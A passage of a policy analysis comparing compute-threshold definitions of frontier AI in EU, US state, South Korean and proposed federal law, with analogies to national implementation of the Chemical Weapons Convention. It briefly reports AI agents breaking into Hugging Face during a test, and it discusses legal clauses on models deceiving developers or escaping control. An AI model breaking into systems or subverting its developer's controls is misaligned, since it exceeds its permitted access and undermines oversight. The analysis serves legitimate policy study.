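The Act can still be interpreted in different ways. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, like its guidelines on what counts as an AI system, don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. If the court rejected the one-third rule, for instance, companies that had relied on it could turn out to have been providers all along. The Act also exists in 24 official languages, and all the versions are equally authentic. Where they diverge, the court compares them and considers the purpose of the rule. A company that checks only the English word "recorded" in the definition of high-impact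 capabilities could therefore be wrong about whether an unpublished test result counts.

National governments keep more freedom in defence and security. The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and member states remain responsible for their own national security. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same model to an army and to civilian customers still has its duties under the Act. The exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that a company trained only for a defence ministry.

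A larger limit is that the duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market. This follows from the Act's purpose, which Article 1, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, gives as improving the EU's internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission includes access over the internet, downloads and models inside an app, as well as internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

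Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. In its 2024 answers, the European Commission says that the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, argues that internal research models and tests before release generally fall outside the Act. The text seems to favour Huijts, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a company that plans to sell its model in the EU must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that the model will meet the test for systemic risk, which may be before training ends, and it must address risks that arise from development. A company that trains the same model in California and never offers it in the EU probably has no obligations under the Act,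 however dangerous the model is before release.

Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The providers of two equally capable models can therefore have different duties for two years if one model was released just before the cutoff and the other just after.

### Has the number changed?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It would do so by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the statute. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This process is slower than the immediate changes that MIRI's draft allows, but much faster than amending the Act.

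The Commission does not appear to have used this power or formally proposed a new figure. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect that day. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, but no new compute threshold.

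Article 51 names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but these point in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computation lets the leading companies use far more of it, so a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models would have to rise. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the example model would no longer be presumed to belong to the category, but it would stay there if its abilities still matched those of the best models.

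## The 10^26 threshold in American and South Korean law

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, but American legislators have mostly settled on a figure ten times higher. Since 2023, a presidential order, a federal export rule, laws in three states and a South Korean decree have all used 10^26 operations, although no treaty required it. A number should be the easiest part of a definition to copy unchanged, and this one has stayed the same, but what counts towards it and what happens to a company that exceeds it have changed several times.

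### A temporary figure

The 10^26 threshold entered American law in October 2023 through President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order defined the models it addressed by their abilities, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. It told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions that determined which models companies had to report. Until the department did so, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests, but the order did not restrict what they could train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the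 department had replaced the temporary threshold.

By then California's legislature had already tried to impose heavier duties at the same threshold. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to take reasonable care that it did not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

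In January 2025 the Commerce Department used the figure for a third purpose, in an export rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights (the trained parameters) of a model above 10^26 operations to most countries. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would in practice have risen whenever someone released a stronger open model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

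None of these measures survived, but on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses 10^26 again. His objection to judging models by size applies equally to the new law. The legislature partly conceded this in the statute's findings, which accept that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. SB 53 was probably acceptable because its duties had changed, and it mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

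### The state laws

New York followed on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes to a stricter bill that the legislature had passed in June. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the technology industry had pressed for the changes. An amending act, signed on 27 March 2026 according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), then replaced almost the whole text. The original was due to take effect ninety days after it became law, so on the dates alone it seems to have been in force for about a week. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

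The entries below come from the four statutory texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) for the version the legislature first passed, and its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for the amended version; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
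|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and over $100m in compute; or distilled from such a model for over $5m | Same as California | Same as California |
| Training that counts | First run, plus the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Not specified for operations; cost covers the final run only | Same as California | Same as California |
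| Who owes the most | Frontier developers with revenue above $500m in the previous year, including affiliates | Anyone who has spent over $100m on compute for frontier models | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harm in view | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in property damage, in one incident | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
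| Internal use | Not "deployment", but large developers must assess its risks and send the state summaries | Counts as deployment, except for developing or testing models or complying with the law | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Safety protocol, safeguards, no deployment at unreasonable risk, incident reports within 72 hours | California's, but 72 hours; also a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | California's, but 72 hours; also a disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
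| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Who may update the definition | Department of Technology recommends changes yearly from 2027 | No procedure | Office in the Department of Financial Services recommends changes yearly from 2028 | Emergency management agency recommends changes yearly from 2029 |

The largest cut to New York's law was the ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was in the first version, but the amended version has no equivalent, and neither do the California and Illinois laws. A company in any of the three states can release a model that it considers very dangerous, provided it describes the risk honestly and follows the framework that it wrote and published itself.

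All three laws in their final form combine three of the five methods for defining danger. They use compute to determine which models are covered, revenue to determine the extent of developers' obligations, and a definition of catastrophic harm to determine which risks developers must assess. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, as under the EU's code of practice.

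### What counts towards the total

The 400-billion-parameter example model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois. However capable the model is, these laws place no duties on its developer for it. The second company's post-training raises the total to 3.8 × 10^25, which is still below the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, the same model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and training it would be a serious violation under MIRI's draft treaty.

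The statutory counting rule adds the original run to "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which causes a problem when two companies share the work. Suppose a company downloads the example model and trains it further with 7 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. On the most natural reading, though, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used 10^26 operations itself. Nobody would then have to publish a transparency report or report an incident.

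Illinois's drafters shortened the definition to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power. Because this omits the words about what the person has used, a regulator could argue that the whole total counts and the second company is therefore covered. By the same argument, a firm that downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and adds a small amount of training could be a frontier developer in Illinois, but probably not in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are outside the New York law. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether the law covers them when they retrain one.

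The shorter wording may also matter during training. On the 16,000 chips from the first example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 217 days and pass the threshold on day 181. A California company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run, since it intends to finish. An Illinois company could argue that it doesn't become one until day 181, although the word "initiates" suggests that it does so at the start. The difference would affect staff who wanted to report a danger before then, because whistleblower protection covers only employees of frontier developers.

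None of the final state texts mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts. A developer that spent 3 × 10^25 operations on synthetic data and 8 × 10^25 on training has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations by the EU's method. A state regulator would probably count only 8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is a bigger omission. A distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute. New York's first version covered distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million. Under the amended text, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, even though developers distill models to use less compute.

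New York did gain something by dropping its cost condition, because such a condition loosens as chips get cheaper, without anyone deciding to loosen it. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the compute and cost conditions in the law's first version roughly coincided in 2025. If prices then halved, a company could use 1.8 × 10^26 operations for $90 million and escape that version.

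The amendment also updated the definition of AI. The original RAISE Act used the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD had dropped in 2023. The amended act and SB 53 follow the newer OECD wording. Illinois's drafters took their definition from a state law on digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses.

Copying has also caused small errors. New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines because it applies size categories only to developers. Illinois copied the penalty, including the undefined term. The online text of the Illinois statute also prints the threshold as "1026" instead of 10^26, presumably because the superscript was lost. No judge would apply the law to every model trained with more than a thousand operations, but a prosecutor might have to explain the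 error.

### Either side of $500 million

A company that trained a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells it is a frontier developer, whether its revenue last year was $510 million or $490 million. When it releases a model, it must publish a short transparency report that includes the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

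Only the company with $510 million has to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and report to the states on the dangers of internal use. It must also file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and help pay for supervision. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to hire an independent auditor.

The states' civil penalties for breaking these rules also apply only to large frontier developers. The company with $490 million in revenue must report an incident, but the attorney general cannot seek a fine under these acts if it doesn't. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation. Even the company above the revenue threshold faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, about 0.2 percent of its revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be at least €15 million.

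The revenue test is easy to apply and spares small firms, but it measures a company's sales in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would count as small. New York's first version counted a developer's spending on compute and would have covered that laboratory. At MIRI's prices, the company with $490 million in revenue would have spent about $120 million on its model, so under that version it would have had the same duties as its rival. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the law. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a laboratory that a large technology company controls can't qualify as small this way.

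### Incidents and internal use

The definition of a reportable incident narrowed even more than the definition of a developer. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must report a model's deception even when it harms no one, if the deception subverts the developer's own controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The amended New York act and the Illinois act use the same list.

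Nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If the models were above the threshold, the deception clause is probably the only one that could apply, and lawyers could argue at length about what the test was designed to elicit. The first version of New York's law covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would have been much easier to apply to the agents, and would also have covered stolen weights even if nobody was injured.

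The same first version treated a company's own use of a model as deployment. A company would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards before using a new model for its internal accounts, for example. An exception covered using a model to develop that same model or to evaluate other models, but apparently not using it to build the next one.

Under the current laws, deployment means giving a model to a third party, and a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Large developers must still decide how they will review extensive internal use, and they must consider the risk that a model gets around oversight. They send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless another reasonable schedule applies. A California developer can specify that schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it. These duties go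 beyond what the EU clearly requires for a model that never reaches its market.

### Who can move the number

No official in any of the three states can change the 10^26 threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of what a model can do. The department must also follow any definition in federal law as far as the statute's purposes allow.

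New York's new office may write rules to implement its act and may add reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the definition. In Illinois, an earlier bill with the same name as the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), was introduced in February 2026 and would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions. The enacted text only calls for the emergency agency to include recommended updates, "if any", in a yearly report first due in 2029.

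All three legislatures kept the power to change the threshold, which SB 1047 would have given to an agency and the EU gave to the Commission. This gives companies some certainty, but any change would need a vote in each legislature to keep the definitions the same. If California moved to 10^27 first, a model could be covered in Illinois but no longer in California.

### South Korea's three conditions

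South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry responsible described the Act as the first national law with safety duties for frontier AI. Parliament left the compute figure to a decree, and the government chose 10^26, with American practice in mind. When the science ministry issued its draft on 8 September 2025, however, no American rule in operation used that number, because Trump had revoked the executive order, the export rule had been abandoned, and Newsom had not yet signed SB 53.

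The decree's threshold covers systems trained with "at least" 10^26 floating-point operations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), while the American laws require more than 10^26. That difference has no practical effect. More importantly, the American laws also count integer operations, which the English accounts of the Korean rule don't mention. A developer that did part of its training in integer formats might be able to argue in South Korea, but not in California, that those operations don't count toward the threshold.

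South Korea applies other criteria in addition to the 10^26 threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's guide for exporters, lists two, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes similar conditions and includes the safety of users. The September draft already required systems to meet further criteria that the minister would announce, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* places the extra criteria in a separate draft notice. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that some drafted provisions were left out of the signed decree, so the exact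 wording of the conditions and the document that now contains them are less certain than the number.

These conditions give developers in South Korea an argument against being regulated that they don't have in the American states. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations will still be a frontier model in California in 2035 unless the legislature changes the law, even if students can train better models by then. In South Korea, its operator could argue that the technology is no longer state of the art. But the South Korean conditions are less predictable, because a company can calculate its operations before training but not whether an official will find a broad impact on fundamental rights.

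Operators of systems that meet all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk management plan and report to the ministry. These duties apply regardless of company size. A revenue test of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) applies to foreign operators with no Korean office, but it only determines whether they must appoint a local representative. An operator below that figure may still need one if it meets a lower threshold for AI revenue or a threshold for number of users.

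The example model is also under the threshold in South Korea, but it could still count as "high-impact" AI, a second category that depends on use. The statute, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists loan assessments among the high-impact uses, so the rules on human oversight and documentation could apply if a Korean bank used the model to assess loans. A system above 10^26 operations could fall into both categories and be subject to both sets of duties, an overlap that Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticises as confusing. The Stimson analysis also mistakenly describes the threshold as operations per second, when it is the total used in training. Each H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would take about 100 billion chips, and the law would not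 cover any existing developer.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) quotes civil society groups who called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent" and companies who feared for their competitiveness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, called compute thresholds a blunt obligation in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) and preferred oversight based on how systems perform. The complaint about bluntness is reasonable, though the additional conditions answer part of it. There is little enforcement to judge so far, because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where serious harm occurs.

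South Korea sets its compute threshold by decree, so it can change the number far more easily than the American states can. The government approved a revised decree in July 2026, less than six months after the first took effect. The changes summarised in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public procurement, start-ups and research institutes, not compute, but they show how quickly the government could change the threshold.

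### Superintelligence in a Senate bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, the same amount as California's maximum for an entire violation.

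The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, three features. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended settings, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. These features are easier to test than the criterion in MIRI's draft treaty, the ability to destroy humanity, but they are much less demanding. Many people would call a system that matches human performance in most domains artificial general intelligence, and a system could meet the bill's definition while remaining far short of the superintelligence in the treaty drafts.

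A prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that a system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, because the compute figure alone determines which developers must submit to testing. The definition mainly guides the department's work, which includes advising Congress on how to prevent or manage such a system. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

### One national definition?

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) presents SB 53 as a possible model for other states while there are no federal standards. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation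 to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its law that July.

By the autumn of 2026 no federal statute appears to have displaced the three laws. The White House Accord of September is voluntary, so it does not displace them either. Congress could still pass a statute that does so before the New York and Illinois laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

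Technology companies that favour pre-emption argue that AI models are national products and that fifty sets of rules would slow development and favour firms with large legal departments. They add that no state can match the federal intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories needed to judge the gravest risks. Differences in state reporting rules give the first argument some support. A developer active in California, New York and Illinois has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but 72 hours to report it to an office in New York's financial regulator and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. It must also renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

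The states can reply that they already have, in effect, one definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common state model emerging from the three statutes. The statutes differ on who counts as a developer, but this affects few companies today. The industry isn't united either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. The complaint about a patchwork therefore applies more to the procedures than to the definition, and legislatures could fix the procedures by agreeing on one form and one deadline. The states' position is awkward, though, because California and Illinois both stop their own cities from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks, presumably for much the same reason that companies want Congress to stop the states.

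The state laws also leave room for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California and New York may let a company report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), another bill from February of that year, would have let developers meet its safety requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements, and so following the EU's definition, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

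Congress could adopt the same definition nationally but attach weaker obligations to it. It could copy the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, make reporting voluntary, and forbid the states to add requirements. The same companies would still be frontier developers, but they would not face the audits, the fines or the 72-hour deadline.

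## How states rewrote the definition of a chemical weapon

California and South Korea adopted the 10^26 threshold without a treaty requiring it, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, obliges its 193 parties to put its bans into national law. Parliaments have therefore had nearly thirty years to rewrite a definition that diplomats had agreed on, and courts have had to interpret the resulting laws.

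### A broad definition and a short list

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical and its precursors (the ingredients that react to make it) as a chemical weapon, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or temporarily incapacitate them. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare.

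This general purpose criterion also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with the permitted purpose. A laboratory may keep a few grams of a nerve agent to test an antidote, but ten tonnes would be a chemical weapon whatever purpose the laboratory claimed.

The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what companies must declare and which sites inspectors visit routinely. According to the UK government's *Annual Report on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals, which have few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Article II mentions the schedules only in connection with verification, so an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon.

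Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, and German troops released it at Ypres in 1915. In 2023 the treaty body's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so the treaty would not have covered the attack if it defined chemical weapons only by those schedules. Adding chlorine to them would help very little. Thousands of waterworks would have to file declarations, and inspectors would still not know who was filling bombs.

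Tear gas could not go on the list, because Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical "not listed in a Schedule" that irritates or disables people briefly. Article I, quoted in the University of Oslo's *Chemical weapons*, forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters even though soldiers may not use it in battle. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered for Britain in November 2026, endorses a Ukrainian report that Russian forces are using riot control agents on the battlefield. Russia has denied using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Identifying the gas would not be enough to settle the dispute, which is about how soldiers used it.

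### Laws in 193 countries

Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Each party must enforce the ban with criminal penalties and apply them to its own citizens abroad. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 166 states that had reported a law by 31 July 2025. Only 130 of these, about two thirds of all parties, had a law with all the basic elements, such as definitions, penalties and controls on listed chemicals. The other 36 had incomplete laws, and the remaining 27 parties had either passed no law or not reported one. The number of states with complete laws was 107 in 2013 and has grown by about two a year since.

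These figures depend on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law answered the latest request for information. Some other governments reported less complete laws than they had previously reported. The OPCW attributes this partly to poor record-keeping.

By July 2025, 148 states had reported a full definition of chemical weapons, but only 139 had reported a full definition of the permitted purposes, which are the main exception to the ban. At least nine states had therefore reported the first definition without the second. This gap may matter less in countries where a general clause gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. Elsewhere, a judge would have to decide which purposes were lawful.

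If an AI treaty did equally well, 63 member states would still lack a complete law after 28 years, and a company looking for a lenient place to train a model could choose among them.

### The British and American versions

The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* and the US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* both start from the definition in Article II of the Convention. The UK act rewords it, while the US act stays close to the original and adds exceptions.

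| | Convention | British act | American act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and quantities | Must be consistent with a permitted purpose | A factor in deciding what the person intended | Same as the Convention |
| Military purposes | Must not depend on toxicity "as a method of warfare" | Unlawful only if, in addition, "the main object" is to kill, harm permanently or incapacitate | Only those of the United States qualify |
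| Law enforcement | Includes domestic riot control | Not specified further | Also includes capital punishment |
| Munitions | "Specifically designed" to cause death or harm | "Designed" to do so | Same as the Convention |
| Self-defence sprays | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Expressly lawful |

The change to types and quantities could decide a case. Suppose a man keeps half a tonne of a toxic pesticide in his garage and intends to use it all on his garden. Under the treaty's wording, the quantity alone could make it a chemical weapon. A British jury would treat the quantity as evidence of his intent, and would have to acquit him if it believed him. That rule is sensible for an offence that carries life imprisonment, but it makes the British definition narrower than the treaty's.

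The "main object" test could also narrow the ban. If soldiers used tear gas to drive an enemy out of a bunker and then shot him, their lawyer could argue that the main object was to move him and that his temporary incapacity was incidental, an argument that is not available under the treaty.

Other changes widen the British definition, such as dropping the word "specifically", which brings in munitions designed partly for another use. The drafters kept the treaty's wording where inspectors would rely on it. Section 18 defines a "chemical weapons production facility" by reference to the Convention and excludes the act's definition of a chemical weapon. The act therefore contains two definitions of a chemical weapon, one for prosecuting people and another for deciding which factories to destroy or convert.

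India's drafters avoided these problems by copying the treaty's first paragraph almost word for word, including the condition on types and quantities, according to the text of the law on Indian Kanoon, an online legal database.

### What Washington added

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by a vote of 74 to 26, with 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). It made the conditions binding on the President (U.S. Senate, 1997). Most did not change the definition of a chemical weapon, but several affected whether anyone could check that the United States was complying with it.

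To meet one condition, Clinton certified that no sample inspectors collect in the United States would be sent to a laboratory abroad. The treaty allows inspectors to send samples to accredited laboratories in other countries when they can't complete the analysis on site. Accredited American laboratories can do the work, but a country that suspected the United States of cheating would have to trust a result from a laboratory in the United States.

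Congress went further in the 1998 act. The US Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the President "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty allows a government to restrict what inspectors see inside a sensitive site, but not to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A president who used this power would comply with US law but put the country in breach of the treaty. No president appears to have done so. Companies have no such power, and the law, as published on govinfo, the US government's publications site, makes it unlawful for anyone to wilfully impede an authorised inspection.

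Congress handled commercial secrets more carefully than the President's power to refuse inspections. The US Code's *Procedures for inspections* bars inspectors from looking at pricing, research or patent data, among other things, "unless required by the Convention". The President's power lacks this exception, which keeps the restriction consistent with the treaty. Where the government needs a search warrant, the warrant provision on govinfo requires the judge to issue it promptly once officials have submitted an affidavit with the required facts.

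The UK Parliament gave foreign inspectors whatever rights of access the treaty's verification annex grants, and barred courts from stopping an inspection. Britain and the United States accepted the same duties, but only the British statute defines inspectors' powers by reference to the treaty.

The Senate also interpreted the rule on tear gas. Under the certification on govinfo, the United States is "not restricted by the Convention" in using riot control agents, even against combatants, in some peacekeeping missions and peacetime operations in conflicts to which it is not a party. The American view is that such uses are not a method of warfare. That reading is possible, but other parties could use similar reasoning for operations they prefer not to call war.

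### Bond v. United States

The clearest dispute over the definition began when Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate, a chemical used in photographic printing, online. At least 24 times over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread the chemicals on her friend's car door, letterbox and front doorknob. The friend usually noticed the powder, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

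Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The chemical weapon charge was strong under the wording of the 1998 act, because both substances could cause death or harm through their chemical action and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction.

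In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, began with the principle that the states, not the federal government, normally punish local crimes. He would not assume that Congress had meant to change this unless it said so clearly. Read literally, the act would make it a federal crime to poison a goldfish, because the definition covers harm to animals. Roberts took that breadth as a reason to doubt that Congress meant the definition literally. He turned to the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", a term few people would use for what Bond did. He added that prosecutors had otherwise used the act for terrorist plots and for substances that could seriously harm many people.

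Justice Scalia thought the statute's text was clear. He argued that legislatures define a term to replace its ordinary meaning, so a court that consults the ordinary meaning anyway is rewriting the statute. He would have overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds instead, because he thought a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks. Justices Thomas and Alito also wanted limits on what the government can do through treaties.

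Scalia's criticism of the reasoning is hard to answer, though the majority's result did little practical damage to the treaty. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault, and federal prosecutors can still use the act against terrorists. But American courts now have to decide whether a poisoning is too local to involve a chemical weapon, although Article II contains no such test. An Indian judge applying almost the same wording could convict in such a case.

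Congress copied the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon faithfully, but applied it to any person. The treaty had applied it to governments and armies, and nobody had small domestic poisonings in mind. The definition now covered a poisoning that grew out of a quarrel between former friends, and in Bond v. United States the Supreme Court used a principle of American federalism to narrow it. In England and Wales, nobody can start a prosecution for using a chemical weapon without the Attorney General's consent, so an official can leave a case like Bond's to the ordinary law of assault before it reaches court, without changing the definition.

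MIRI concedes that its definition of AI might include spellcheckers. An American statute that copied the definition would invite a similar response, because a judge could doubt that Congress meant to restrict every small research project it covered. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP would give a judge less reason for doubt, and a large data centre is hard to treat as a local matter.

### Percentages and new entries

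The schedules have also caused disagreements, although a list should be easier to apply consistently than a purpose test. Factories often make listed chemicals as part of a mixture. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with low concentrations of these chemicals from declaration, but it left the threshold to later guidelines, so states chose their own. The United States required declarations of Schedule 2 chemicals only when a mixture contained at least 30 percent, while some other countries set much lower limits.

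A plant in the United States that made 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 5 percent of a toxic Schedule 2 chemical would have produced 50 tonnes of the chemical without having to declare it. A plant with the same output in a country with a 1 percent limit would have had to declare it and might have been inspected.

In 2000 the parties agreed on a concentration limit of 30 percent for Schedule 3 chemicals and for the precursors in Schedule 2. They did not agree on limits for the three toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until 2009. Companies need not declare mixtures containing 1 percent or less of these three. Mixtures containing up to 10 percent are also exempt if the yearly amount is small enough, which means less than a tonne for two of the three. The plant in the example would have to declare its 50 tonnes. Each government still had to write the new limits into its own rules. A shared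 compute threshold could raise the same problem over synthetic data.

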